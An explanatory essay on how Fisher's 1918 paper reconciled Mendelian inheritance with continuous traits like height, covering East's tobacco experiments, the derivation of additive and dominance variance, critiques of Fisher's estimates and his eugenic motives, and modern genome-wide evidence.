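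Another of East's counts, 1,906 yellow kernels and 181 white, was less convincing. He thought it reasonably close to the expected 1,956 and 131, but chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. He may have mistaken some pale yellow kernels for white, as he believed he had on another ear.

With four factors, only one plant in 256 would lack all the plus alleles, and East observed that few breeders reported families that large. In a smaller family the extreme types would probably be missing, so the breeder would see what looked like a blend.

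### East's tobacco flowers

Seed colour has a recognisable white class, but a trait such as length does not, so East looked for evidence in how widely each generation varied. His 1916 study, reprinted in the Bussey Institution's *Contributions from the Laboratory of Genetics* (1919), describes a cross between two varieties of *Nicotiana longiflora*, a relative of tobacco, one of which has flowers more than twice as long as the other. He chose flower length because growing conditions hardly affect it. In a related species, starved plants in small pots had leaves no longer than 7 inches, while sister plants in the field had 30-inch leaves, but their flowers were the same size.

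Both varieties normally fertilise themselves, so East could treat them as nearly pure. First-generation hybrids between pure parents all inherit the same alleles, so any variation among them should come from the environment. In the second generation, segregation produces many different combinations of alleles, so the flowers should vary more. If the hereditary material had blended, we would have no reason to expect this increase.

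| | Plants | Average length (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-flowered parent variety, 1911 | 125 | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Long-flowered parent variety, 1911 | 88 | 93.2 | 2.3 |
| First generation | 173 | 63.5 | 2.9 |
| Second generation, one family | 211 | 67.5 | 5.9 |
| Second generation, another family | 233 | 69.8 | 6.8 |

The variance in the second generation was four to five times that in the first. Subtracting the first generation's variance, as an estimate of the environment's share, leaves a genetic variance of about 26 in one family and 38 in the other. These variances allow a rough estimate of the number of factors. In the additive model, pure parents that differ at n factors are 2n steps apart, and the genetic variance in the second generation is n/2, measured in squared steps. So n equals the squared difference between the parents divided by eight times the genetic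 variance. For East's flowers, this gives about 13 factors in one family and 9 in the other. The true number is probably larger, because the calculation assumes all factors have equal effects and all the plus alleles came from the long-flowered parent.

William Castle, a Harvard zoologist who doubted the theory, had objected in 1914 that this increase in variability was "the only evidence of Mendelism in size crosses". East replied with eight requirements that the theory had to meet. For example, plants from different parts of the second generation's range should produce families with different averages. A self-fertilised plant's family should also never be more variable than the family the plant came from, because self-fertilisation reduces the differences between paired alleles.

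East admitted that his tobacco did not meet all eight requirements. The parental sizes should reappear in a large enough second generation, but hardly any of his 444 plants came near them. This is not surprising, because with ten equal factors each parental type would appear only about once in a million plants. East then bred from plants with unusually short or long flowers. By the fifth generation, one family averaged 42 mm and another 88 mm, close to the two original varieties. Of the 15 families he grew after the second generation, 13 were less variable than the families they came from. He attributed the two exceptions to small samples.

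The recovered extremes are strong evidence for segregation and against blending. But East warned against settling such a broad question with one set of experiments. He pointed to the work of more than a dozen breeders and thought a Mendelian could explain all of it.

Porter observes that by 1918 biologists widely accepted that many discrete factors could together produce continuous variation. But the breeders' evidence came from pure varieties, planned crosses and several generations of self-fertilisation. None of these was available for human height, the trait that Galton and Pearson had measured most carefully, so the evidence for height would have to come from the correlations between relatives.

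## How does Fisher's 1918 derivation work?

Fisher came across Pearson's papers on evolution while studying mathematics at Cambridge. He taught school for most of the First World War, because his eyesight was too poor for the army, and worked on heredity in his own time. Leonard Darwin, one of Charles Darwin's sons, suggested the inquiry that became the 1918 paper. Fisher finished a version by June 1916 and submitted it to the Royal Society, which sent it to two referees, a biometrician and a Mendelian.

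In July 1916, Pearson advised against publishing Fisher's paper (*Referee's report by Karl Pearson*, 1916), and in August the other referee, Bateson's former partner Punnett, did the same (*Referee's report by Reginal Crundall Punnett*, 1916). *Peer reviewers rejected Fisher's paper that defined variance* (White, 2013) calls this a rejection, but according to *Ronald Aylmer Fisher, 1890-1962* (Yates and Mather, 1963), Fisher withdrew the paper on the referees' recommendation. Both referees felt unable to judge parts of the paper, according to a summary quoted by a reader beneath White's article.

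The Royal Society of Edinburgh published Fisher's *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* on 1 October 1918. Fisher, who was 28, paid part of the cost. He later succeeded both referees as professor, Pearson at University College London in 1933 and Punnett at Cambridge in 1943.

Fisher's 1918 paper is hard to follow. His eyesight was so poor as a schoolboy that he could not work by electric light, so a teacher at Harrow taught him mathematics in the evenings without pencil or paper. Yates and Mather think this is why he could solve problems in his head, and why other statisticians struggled to understand him. Several printed formulas also contain mistakes. *Commentary on R.A. Fisher's Paper on the Correlation between Relatives* (Moran and Smith, 1966) reprints the whole text with corrections and fills in the missing steps. The formulas below follow that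 version.

### Why variances add

Fisher wanted to divide the variation in a trait such as height among its causes. Standard deviations are unsuitable for this because they cannot simply be added. If one cause alone would give a population a standard deviation of 3 cm, and an independent cause alone would give it 4 cm, the two together give 5 cm, not 7. Their squares can be added (9 + 16 = 25), so Fisher used the squared standard deviation. He named it the "variance", a term statisticians still use.

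To see why variances add, suppose that one cause moves a person's height x cm away from the average and another moves it y cm. The square of the total deviation is

(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y²

If the causes are independent, the products xy average zero over the population, since positive and negative ones cancel. The average of the left-hand side is then the sum of the two variances. This requires the effects to add. Moran and Smith point out that it would not hold for causes that multiply each other's effects.

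Fisher could now say what percentage of the variance each cause produced. He warned against loose phrases such as "percentage of causation", because variance describes a population, not an individual. If inherited differences account for 80 per cent of the variance in height, giving everybody the same alleles would reduce the variance to 20 per cent of its original size. It does not follow that 80 per cent of any one person's height is due to heredity.

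### A single factor

For a height factor with alleles T and t, Fisher measured effects from the midpoint between the two pure types, so that TT has the value a and tt has the value −a. The heterozygote, Tt, has the value d, which measures dominance. If d is 0, there is no dominance, and if d equals a, T is completely dominant. Fisher let d take any value, including values outside the range from −a to a.

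| Type | Value | Frequency | Frequency under random mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | a | P | p² |
| Tt | d | 2Q | 2pq |
| tt | −a | R | q² |

Here p is the frequency of T in the population and q is the frequency of t. The average value is m = Pa + 2Qd − Ra, and the variance due to the factor is

P(a − m)² + 2Q(d − m)² + R(a + m)²

Suppose that T is completely dominant, with a = d = 1, and the alleles are equally common. Three-quarters of people have the value 1 and a quarter have the value −1. The average is 0.5, so the variance is ¾ × 0.5² + ¼ × 1.5², or 0.75.

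Only part of this variance makes relatives alike. A parent passes on one allele, not a pair, so a TT parent and a Tt parent who look the same differ in the children they are likely to have. The steps from tt to Tt and from Tt to TT each add one T, but dominance makes the first step change the visible trait a lot and the second change it little or not at all. Fisher needed to separate the variance that follows the number of T alleles from the variance caused by these unequal effects.

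### Fitting a straight line

He did this by drawing the best straight line through the three values. Imagine a graph with the number of T alleles (0, 1 or 2) along the bottom and the value up the side. The line gives tt, Tt and TT the values c − b, c and c + b, where b is the slope. Fisher chose b and c to make the average squared error as small as possible, counting each type by its frequency:

P(c + b − a)² + 2Q(c − d)² + R(c − b + a)²

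Under random mating, the slope is b = a − (p − q)d. This is the average change in value when a T replaces one t in a randomly chosen person. If the person's other allele is T, which has probability p, the value changes from d to a. If it is t, which has probability q, the value changes from −a to d. The average change is therefore p(a − d) + q(a + d), which equals b.

In the example of complete dominance, p and q are equal and the slope is 1:

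| Type | Frequency | Actual value | Value on the line | Deviation from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Tt | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| tt | 1/4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The values on the line have a variance of 0.5, and the deviations from it have a variance of 0.25. Together they make up the full 0.75. The two parts always add up like this, because the deviations from a best-fitting line are uncorrelated with the values on it. For any factor under random mating, the two parts are

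additive variance = 2pq[a − (p − q)d]²

dominance variance = (2pqd)²

Charlesworth and Edwards write the first formula with a plus sign instead of a minus sign only because they give the value −a to the type with two copies of the allele whose frequency is p.

The name "additive variance" can mislead, because a large additive share does not show that dominance is weak. In the example, T is completely dominant, yet two-thirds of the variance is additive. The split also changes with the frequencies of the alleles, even if their effects stay the same, so the additive variance describes a factor in a particular population. If 90 per cent of the alleles are T, dominance accounts for 82 per cent of the factor's variance. If only 10 per cent are T, it accounts for 5 per cent. When T is rare, hardly anyone is TT, so nearly everyone has the value for tt or Tt, and a straight line can pass close to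 both of those values even if it misses the value for TT.

### From one factor to many

If the factors are independent, their variances add up too. Let A be the total additive variance of all the factors and D their total dominance variance. If the environment contributes a variance of E, the whole variance of the trait is

V = A + D + E

Fisher used Greek letters for A and D. Pearson's 1904 model had assumed that all factors were equally important, that their alleles were equally common, and that dominance was always complete. Fisher dropped all three assumptions. The correlations he derived depend only on the totals, so he did not need to know how many factors affect height or identify any of them. He also allowed for factors with more than two alleles and found that the formulas stay the same.

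### Parent and child

To find the parental correlation, Fisher asked how a tall father's alleles differ from other people's. For any one factor, they hardly differ. Suppose height in a population has a standard deviation of 6 cm and depends on 100 equal factors, with equally common alleles, no dominance and no environmental variation. For a given factor, a quarter of all men are TT, compared with about 28.5 per cent of men who are 6 cm taller than average.

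If these men marry at random, this small excess of T makes their children 0.03 cm taller than average. The same thing happens for each of the 100 factors, so the children are 3 cm above average in total, half as far as their fathers. This is Galton's regression, derived from Mendel's rules. Fisher's argument is approximate, since it treats each factor's effect as very small, but Moran and Smith show that the result is exact.

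Later geneticists also used them to work out a quicker route. A person's value for one factor has three parts: a contribution from each of the two alleles, as given by the straight line, and a dominance deviation that depends on the pair. Each allele's contribution accounts for half of the additive variance. A parent and child share the allele that the parent passed on. Under random mating, the child's other allele comes from an unrelated person, so it is independent of the parent's alleles.

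The shared allele gives parent and child a covariance of A/2. (The covariance is the average product of their deviations from the mean, and dividing it by V turns it into a correlation.) Hence

parental correlation = A/(2V)

D does not appear in the numerator of this fraction, so dominance lowers the parental correlation only by making V larger. D is absent because knowing one of a person's alleles does not help predict their dominance deviation. In the example of complete dominance, a child who receives a T from one parent is equally likely to receive a T from the other, with a deviation of −0.5, or a t, with a deviation of +0.5. The average is zero, as it is for a child who receives a t.

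It is easy to check the formula by counting. The table gives deviations from the population average of 0.5:

| Parent | Frequency | Parent's deviation | Children's average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 1/4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Tt | 1/2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| tt | 1/4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The average product is ¼ × 0.25 + 0 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.25. Dividing this by the variance of 0.75 gives a correlation of 1/3, the same as the formula gives.

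### Brothers and sisters

Siblings, unlike a parent and child, can share both alleles. Two brothers have an even chance of receiving the same copy of a factor from their mother, and likewise from their father. They therefore share both copies a quarter of the time, one copy half the time, and neither a quarter of the time.

On average, then, they share one copy out of two, just like a parent and child, and this contributes A/2 to their covariance. But when they share both copies they also have the same dominance deviation, whatever it is. This happens a quarter of the time and adds D/4:

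fraternal correlation = (A/2 + D/4)/V

Without environmental variation, dominance lowers the fraternal correlation exactly half as much as it lowers the parental one. Fisher stressed that this is true regardless of the factors' importance, degrees of dominance or allele frequencies.

Fisher also corrected the mistaken idea that the fraternal correlation is lower in small families. Some earlier writers had assumed that if four types of children are equally likely, a family of four will contain one of each, which would make brothers less likely to share a type. But each child inherits its alleles independently of its siblings, so family size does not affect the correlation.

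The same counting works for other relatives. The covariances under random mating, which Charlesworth and Edwards set out in modern notation, are:

| Relatives | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Identical twins | A + D |
| Siblings | A/2 + D/4 |
| Parent and child | A/2 |
| Double first cousins | A/4 + D/16 |
| Grandparent and grandchild, uncle and nephew, half-siblings | A/4 |
| First cousins | A/8 |

Double first cousins are the children of two siblings who married two siblings from another family. They can inherit the same pair of alleles, one through each parent, so dominance makes them more alike. Ordinary first cousins are related through only one parent each, so they can inherit at most one allele in common.

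### Telling dominance from the environment

Yule had concluded in 1906 that from the correlations alone it is "impossible to distinguish" the effects of dominance from those of the environment, as Hill quotes him. Fisher accepted most of Yule's analysis but found what he called "a remarkable exception". Three cases show how it works. In each, a = 1 and the alleles are equally common, so A is 0.5:

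| | D | E | V | Parental correlation | Fraternal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dominance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Complete dominance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| No dominance, but environmental variation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The row for complete dominance contains the two values that Pearson had found too low in 1904. The parental correlation is the same in that row and the one below it, so the fraternal correlation is needed to tell them apart. It differs because siblings sometimes share a dominance deviation, while this kind of environmental variation is specific to each person.

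A researcher can also work backwards from the two correlations. Under random mating, subtracting one formula from the other gives

D/V = 4 × (fraternal − parental)

E/V = 1 + 2 × parental − 4 × fraternal

If the parent–offspring correlation is 1/3 and the sibling correlation is 5/12, these equations imply that dominance accounts for a third of the variance and the environment for none. If both correlations are 1/3, the environment accounts for a third and dominance for none.

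The method multiplies the difference between two correlations by four, so an error of 0.02 in the difference becomes an error of 0.08 in the share due to dominance. Fisher therefore needed accurate measurements of many families, which he took from Pearson and Lee.

### Why do siblings differ?

Fisher opened the paper with a puzzle about the heights of brothers, which had a correlation of about 0.54 in Pearson and Lee's data. If the variance among men in general is V and the correlation between brothers is r, the variance among brothers in the same family is V(1 − r). So about 46 per cent of the variance in height was among men with the same parents and ancestors.

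Fisher thought upbringing could not account for so much of the variation within families. Galton and Pearson had found that the environmental conditions they could measure had little effect on height, and the identical twins Galton studied differed much less than ordinary brothers. Fisher suggested that most of the variation within families comes from segregation. A parent who is TT gives every child the same allele, but a Tt parent gives T to some children and t to others. When many factors affect a trait, most parents are heterozygous for some of them, so their children receive different combinations.

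In the model, the variance within a family is what remains after subtracting the siblings' covariance from V:

variance among siblings = A/2 + 3D/4 + E

Even with no dominance and identical upbringings, the variance among siblings is half that of the whole population. If the population's standard deviation is 6 cm, the standard deviation among siblings is about 4.2 cm.

Segregation also restores exactly the half of the variance that blending would remove. If all the variance is additive and equals A, the averages of unrelated couples have a variance of A/2, and segregation adds another A/2 among each couple's children, bringing the total back to A. Fisher's model explained the spread among siblings that Galton had measured but could not account for.

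### When like marries like

The argument so far depends on random mating, but husbands and wives in the families Pearson and Lee studied tended to be similar in height. Fisher devoted the most difficult part of the paper to this problem.

If tall people tend to marry tall people, a child who inherits a plus allele for one factor from one parent is slightly more likely to inherit plus alleles for other factors from the other parent. This makes each pair of factors very slightly associated, but 100 factors make 4,950 pairs, and the small associations add up. The products that averaged zero under random mating are now positive on average, so the variance of the population rises.

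Fisher worked out the size of this increase by considering two factors at a time. Two factors give nine types of people and 45 possible kinds of couple, and he looked for the frequencies at which the population would stop changing. There is a shorter way to reach the same answer. Let A₀ be the additive variance under random mating, A its new value, and g the correlation between partners' additive values (their values on the straight lines, summed over all factors). The average of the two parents now has a variance of A(1 + g)/2. Segregation still adds about A₀/2, because assortative mating makes heterozygotes only very slightly rarer. When the population has settled down,

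A = A(1 + g)/2 + A₀/2

and so A = A₀/(1 − g). If g is 0.2, the additive variance rises by a quarter. Nearly all of the increase is between families.

Assortative mating also raises the correlation between parent and child. Suppose that A is 80 per cent of V and that people choose partners partly by height, so that partners' heights have a correlation of 0.25. Parents who are 10 cm taller than average have additive values that average 8 cm above the mean. Their partners average 2.5 cm above the mean in height and 2 cm above it in additive value. Children receive half of each parent's additive value, so they average 5 cm above the mean. The parent–child correlation is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.4 if A were still 80 per cent of V but people mated at random.

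Fisher was unsure whether people really chose partners by height, because couples also resembled each other in forearm length, which few people consider when choosing a spouse. He therefore considered that the resemblance might begin in the factors themselves, for example because genetically similar couples have more children. Dominance and the environment would then partly hide the resemblance, so the correlation between partners' additive values would be higher than that between their heights. With the figures above, g would be 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, instead of 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. Fisher made the calculations on more than one assumption and hoped that accurate correlations between grandparents and grandchildren would eventually show which was right.

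### The ancestral law again

In the same family, the children average 5 cm above the mean, all of it additive. With g at 0.2, their partners' additive values average 1 cm above the mean, so the grandchildren average (5 + 1)/2, or 3 cm, above it. The great-grandchildren average 1.8 cm above it. The correlations with a parent, grandparent and great-grandparent are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. Each further generation multiplies the correlation by (1 + g)/2, which is 0.6 here. Under random mating, g is 0, so the correlation halves each generation.

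Fisher's derivation ended with the correlations, which the biometricians had expected to fall geometrically. He called the law of ancestral heredity "a necessary consequence of the factorial mode of inheritance".

The law's original form, a set of weights for predicting a child from each generation of ancestors, also follows from Fisher's model. The simplest case is random mating, with environmental effects that relatives do not share. To predict a child, a breeder needs to estimate the parents' additive values. A parent's own height is one clue, but dominance and the environment make it unreliable. The parent's ancestors supply another. The best estimate gives some weight k to the parent's height and the remaining 1 − k to what the ancestors would lead one to expect. That expectation comes from the grandparents in the same way, with weight k on their heights and 1 − k on what their own ancestors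 suggest. The weights on the average of each generation, going back from the parents, are therefore

k, k(1 − k), k(1 − k)², …

They fall geometrically and add up to 1, just as Galton wanted. The value of k depends only on the additive share of the variance:

A/V = k(1 + k)/(1 + k²)

| A/V | Parents | Grandparents | Great-grandparents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
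| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The less reliable the parents' heights are, the more the earlier generations help with prediction. Galton's series of ½, ¼, ⅛ is correct for a trait whose additive share is 60 per cent. Such a trait has a parental correlation of 0.3, the figure Pearson calculated from Galton's series in 1898. Galton was wrong to apply the same series to every trait, because the correct series depends on the trait.

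These weights apply to a trait that many factors influence. Saunders's campions, where one factor decides whether a plant is hairy, are still a counterexample to Galton's rule. A straight-line prediction from the ancestors' appearance can be the best available on average and still leave out information that a breeder could get by working out which alleles a particular plant carries.

### What the model assumes

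Fisher's formulas need fewer assumptions than Pearson's did, but they still rest on several:

- **Effects of different factors add up.** Fisher introduced the word "epistacy" for departures from this and worked out the consequences for pairs of factors, but he left it out of most of the paper. Charlesworth and Edwards credit Clark Cockerham and Oscar Kempthorne with explicit formulas in the 1950s.
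- **There are many factors, each with a small effect.** The treatment of assortative mating depends on this. The basic parental and fraternal formulas do not.
- **Factors pass to the next generation independently.** Fisher knew that some factors tend to stay together, as T. H. Morgan had found in fruit flies. He argued that factors which always stay together give the same results as independent ones. Moran and Smith find serious gaps in the argument for cases between these extremes, although they show that the parental correlation is unaffected.
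- **The population is stable.** No type has more children than another, and assortative mating has gone on long enough for the variance to stop rising.
- **Sex makes no difference to transmission.** Fisher did not discuss factors on the sex chromosomes, which sons and daughters inherit differently.
- **Environmental effects are independent of a person's alleles, and relatives do not share them.**

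The assumption about shared environments matters most for separating dominance from upbringing. In the earlier case with no dominance and an environmental variance of 0.25, both correlations are 1/3. If a quarter of this environmental variance came from conditions that siblings share with each other but not with their parents, such as the food in their childhood home, the siblings' covariance would rise by 0.0625. The parental correlation would still be 1/3, but the fraternal correlation would become 5/12, the same as with complete dominance and no environmental variation. Fisher's equations would then attribute a third of the total variance to dominance when there was none.

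## Did Fisher's theory fit the measurements, then and since?

Fisher tested his formulas on the family measurements that Pearson and Lee had published in 1903. The sex of parent and child had made no significant difference, so he averaged over it, which left three correlations for each of three traits:

| | Height | Arm span | Forearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband and wife | 0.2804 | 0.1989 | 0.1977 |
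| Parent and child | 0.5066 | 0.4541 | 0.4180 |
| Siblings | 0.5433 | 0.5351 | 0.4619 |

If people choose partners by height, the correlation between parent and child equals the additive share of the variance multiplied by (1 + m)/2, where m is the correlation between husbands and wives. For height, the parent-child correlation was 0.5066 and m was 0.2804, so the additive share is 2 × 0.5066/1.2804, or 79 per cent. With that much additive variance and no dominance, siblings should have a correlation of 0.48, but the observed figure was 0.54. In Fisher's equations, the excess of 0.06 comes from dominance. Siblings share only a quarter of the dominance variance, so dominance accounts for 24 per cent of the total variance.

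The additive and dominance shares cannot add up to more than 1, but for two of the three traits they did:

| Share of variance | Height | Arm span | Forearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.791 | 0.758 | 0.698 |
| Dominance | 0.239 | 0.397 | 0.259 |
| All genetic causes | 1.031 | 1.155 | 0.957 |

For height, the overshoot is small enough to be an accident of sampling. For arm span, heredity would have to account for more than 115 per cent of the variance, which Fisher called "inexplicably high". The three totals averaged 1.05, so he concluded that the data gave no support to any cause of variation except heredity. He then set the genetic share of height at exactly 1 and divided it up:

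| Source of variation in height | Share |
|---|---|
| Additive variance, as it would be under random mating | 62% |
| Extra additive variance from assortative mating | 17% |
| Dominance | 21% |
| Environment | None |

Fisher thought it "very unlikely that so much as 5 per cent" of the variance came from causes that were not heritable.

### How strong was the test?

Fisher had three correlations for each trait and three unknown shares of its variation, so his equations could match almost any measurements. They could fail only by giving an impossible answer, as they did for arm span. For height, only the additive share, 79 per cent, comes from the data. Fisher set the environment's share to zero and attributed the rest to dominance.

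By assuming that the environment had no effect, Fisher could predict the sibling correlation from the other two correlations. He predicted 0.536 for height and 0.473 for the forearm, close to the observed 0.543 and 0.462. For arm span he predicted 0.496, but the observed value was 0.535, a gap of about twice the standard error he gave.

Moran and Smith could not work out what Fisher meant by his standard errors. He gave a standard error of 0.072 for the genetic share, but the standard deviation of his three values is 0.100. He seems to have treated the three traits as three measurements of one true value. Even on that assumption, the evidence for the 5 per cent claim is weak. If the true genetic share were 0.95, three values with this much scatter would average 1.05 or more about one time in nine.

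The answer also depends on why husbands and wives are alike. Fisher did the calculation on both of his assumptions and then on a mixture of the two, for which he used Pearson and Lee's estimates of how far people chose partners by each trait. The environment's share comes out very differently:

| Why couples are alike | Height | Arm span | Forearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose by the trait | −3% | −15% | 4% |
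| The resemblance begins in their factors | 12% | −3% | 19% |
| A mixture of the two | −1% | −4% | 11% |

The mixture leaves an average of just under 2 per cent of the variance to the environment. But if the resemblance between spouses begins in the Mendelian factors, which Fisher thought likely for arm span, the environment accounts for 12 per cent of the variance in height. His limit of 5 per cent assumes that the resemblance does not begin there, although he said the question was still open.

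### Siblings grow up together

Fisher's equations also cannot separate the effect of dominance from that of an environment that only siblings share. Such an environment could explain all of the siblings' excess resemblance in height by accounting for only 6 per cent of the variance. The additive share would still be 79 per cent, and other environmental differences and errors of measurement would make up the remaining 15 per cent. This version fits all three correlations as well as Fisher's does, but it attributes 21 per cent of the variance to environment and measurement error, and none to dominance.

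Shared environment also removes the puzzle about arm span, for which the siblings' excess was 0.10. Fisher needed a dominance variance of 40 per cent to produce that excess, but a shared environment of 10 per cent would also produce it and keep the total below 100 per cent.

The American geneticist Sewall Wright made this objection in 1931. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, agrees that Fisher's high estimate of dominance was probably wrong and attributes the error to his neglect of shared environments. In his 1922 paper, Fisher had tried to explain why dominance should account for about a third of genetic variance. That explanation is no longer accepted, but Charlesworth regards the paper as the foundation of modern population genetics because of the methods Fisher invented for it.

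Geneticists still find it hard to separate the effects of dominance from those of a shared sibling environment. *Heritability of Cardiovascular and Personality Traits in 6,148 Sardinians* reports that both predict the same resemblance for most pairs of relatives. The choice between them can matter a great deal, since allowing for dominance raised the average heritability of body measurements in that study from 0.51 to 0.80.

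Fisher's figures also disagreed with the published data on first cousins. His main assumption implied a correlation of 0.18 between cousins' heights. Ethel Elderton, who worked in Pearson's eugenics laboratory, had found an average of 0.34 for measured traits, which she lowered to 0.27 after making allowances. Even the lower figure was slightly above the 0.265 that other researchers had found for eye colour in uncles and nephews. Fisher pointed out that no theory of inheritance could make cousins as alike as uncles and nephews, and he asked for better records of complete families. The records may well have been at fault, but related families also often live in similar conditions, which would make cousins more alike than heredity alone would. Fisher did not pursue that possibility.

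### The eugenic interest

Fisher had political reasons to care about the 5 per cent. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes him as a founder member of the Cambridge University Eugenics Society. In 1911, while still an undergraduate, he told its members that he had devoted himself almost entirely to biometry and Mendelism, the two lines of research "of particular interest in Eugenics". Leonard Darwin, who suggested the 1918 inquiry, was president of the Eugenics Education Society, which wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children.

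Fisher ended the 1918 paper by inviting the closest scrutiny of his result, partly because of "the practical importance of the predominant influence of natural inheritance". He soon wrote a shorter account for the *Eugenics Review*. If upbringing hardly affects how people differ, social reform seems futile and selective breeding the only lasting remedy. Punnett had already drawn that conclusion in a textbook, writing that education is to man "what manure is to the pea". Fisher's percentages appeared to give it a numerical basis. In 1927 Fisher signed an appeal for geneticists to support the Eugenics Society, which was campaigning to legalise the sterilisation of people it considered mentally unfit.

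The eugenic conclusion would not follow even if the 5 per cent were correct. A share of variance describes differences among people under the conditions they live in. Pearson and Lee's volunteers were mostly middle class, so their children probably differed little in diet, and the environment could matter much more in a population that included the poor. If better food made everyone 5 cm taller, heredity's share of the variance would not change. Measurements of height are also not evidence about the mental traits that most concerned eugenicists.

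*The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (2021) gives a more favourable account of his motives, in which Darwin's theory fascinated him from an early age and he quickly saw that Mendel's discovery removed the problem of blending. He could easily have had both motives. His formulas allow the environment any share, so they do not favour eugenics. His commitments are more likely to have affected how readily he accepted an estimate of zero for that share.

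### What the infinitesimal model proves

Fisher treated the effect of each factor as very small. Later geneticists developed this into the infinitesimal model, in which the number of factors grows without limit while the effect of each shrinks towards zero. In 2017 Nick Barton, Alison Etheridge and Amandine Véber proved that, under this model, the genetic values of a couple's children follow a normal curve centred on the parents' average. The width of the curve depends on how closely the parents are related but not on how tall they are. *Fisher's infinitesimal model* (Turelli 2017) explains the result.

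Galton had noticed that the heights of children within a family vary by about the same amount whatever the height of the parents, and this is what a trait with many factors should show. With 100 equal factors and equally common alleles, the average person has 100 height-increasing ("plus") alleles out of 200 and is heterozygous for 50 factors. Someone two standard deviations taller has about 114 plus alleles but is still heterozygous for about 49 factors, so segregation produces almost as much variety among that person's children. If there were only one factor, the tallest parents would all have two plus alleles, and their children would not vary genetically in height.

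The theorem requires the factors' effects to be mostly additive, though it allows some kinds of interaction. It holds even when a breeder selects the parents, because segregation reshuffles the alleles in their offspring. Breeders often make the stronger assumption that genetic values in the whole population stay normally distributed while selection continues. Turelli points out that this is strictly true only if selection is very weak or takes a special mathematical form, although predictions based on it are surprisingly accurate.

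Linkage, the tendency of neighbouring factors to be inherited together, also affects the long-term response to selection. With independent factors, steady selection improves a trait by the same amount in every generation. Tourrette and Martin (2024), in *Singular effect of linkage on long-term genetic gain in Fisher's infinitesimal model*, placed infinitely many factors along a chromosome and found that the gain per generation falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the total gain has no limit.

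Fisher's theory describes what would happen if a trait depended on many small factors. Geneticists had to look for those factors to find out whether height depends on them.

### Twelve thousand variants

In a genome-wide association study, researchers read people's DNA at a great many places where it commonly differs between individuals. At each place they count how many copies of one allele each person has (0, 1 or 2) and fit a straight line relating the trait to that count. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* notes that this is essentially Fisher's method of 1918. Fisher had to work with the total for all factors, but these studies estimate a slope for each place separately.

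Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants, about three-quarters of them of European ancestry. They tested nearly 1.4 million variants and found 12,111 independently associated with height. In people of European ancestry outside the original sample, these variants together accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in height, an average of about one part in 30,000 each.

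This is strong evidence for Fisher's hypothesis, because if a few common factors caused most of the variation in height, much smaller studies would have found them. A simple sum of small effects also predicted the heights of new people fairly well, as his additive model requires. Bateson and Saunders's guess of four or five pairs of alleles was too low by a factor of thousands.

Many of the 12,111 variants are probably markers that lie close to the DNA that affects height, so the number of variants is not quite the number of factors. The variants predict height less well in people of other ancestries, accounting for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variance. Yengo and colleagues think this is probably because allele frequencies, and the associations between neighbouring variants, differ between populations. The variants' effects are similar across populations. The variants cluster in about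 21 per cent of the genome, so height depends on a great many places in the DNA but apparently not on all of them.

### Dominance since Fisher

Fisher's estimate that dominance accounted for 21 per cent of the variance in height has held up less well. That was a large share, a quarter of the variance he attributed to the factors themselves (21 out of 83). If the two alleles of a factor are equally common, the heterozygote has to lie at least four-fifths of the way from the midpoint to one of the pure types to produce a share that large. Fisher accepted this and saw no reason to think dominance in height was incomplete.

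Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive variance usually makes up more than half of the genetic variance and often nearly all of it. *Partitioning Phenotypic Variance Due to Parent-of-Origin Effects Using Genomic Relatedness Matrices* used DNA from about 5,000 people to estimate dominance directly for 36 traits. On average, dominance accounted for 2.6 per cent of the variance and additive effects for 31 per cent. But the errors were around 15 percentage points, so a study of this size could easily miss substantial dominance in any one trait. Charlesworth reports a consensus that there is little evidence for dominance variance in human body size.

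Results from animals are closer to Fisher's figure. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* examined 584 traits in pigs, rats and mice. In the 425 traits where dominance accounted for more than 5 per cent of the variance, it made up about a quarter of the genetic variance. Leaving out the other traits raises the average. The pigs were also second-generation crosses, in which the two alleles of a factor tend to be about equally common. This makes dominance variance larger than it would be with the unequal frequencies typical of human populations.

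Strong dominance can occur alongside a large additive variance, as in Fisher's own formulas. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred* reanalysed data on human height with models that gave priority to dominance or to interactions between genes. Each accounted for more of the variance than the usual additive model. The modern evidence therefore counts against the share of the variance that Fisher attributed to dominance, and so against his reason for thinking dominance nearly complete, but it leaves open how individual factors behave.

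His figure for assortative mating looks more accurate. The 17 per cent of the variance he attributed to it is about 22 per cent of the additive variance. Zhang, Sakaue and colleagues, in *The contribution of gametic phase disequilibrium to the heritability of complex traits*, measured the associations that non-random mating creates between alleles on different chromosomes and found that these can contribute 10 to 27 per cent of heritability.

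### Whole genomes and rare variants

Family studies usually put the heritability of height at about 80 per cent, twice what Yengo and colleagues' variants could account for. Much of the gap has now closed. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people, including variants too rare for earlier studies to cover. They could account for an average of about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives across 34 traits. Clark, who announced the results for the University of Queensland, gives a genetic share of 74 per cent for height.

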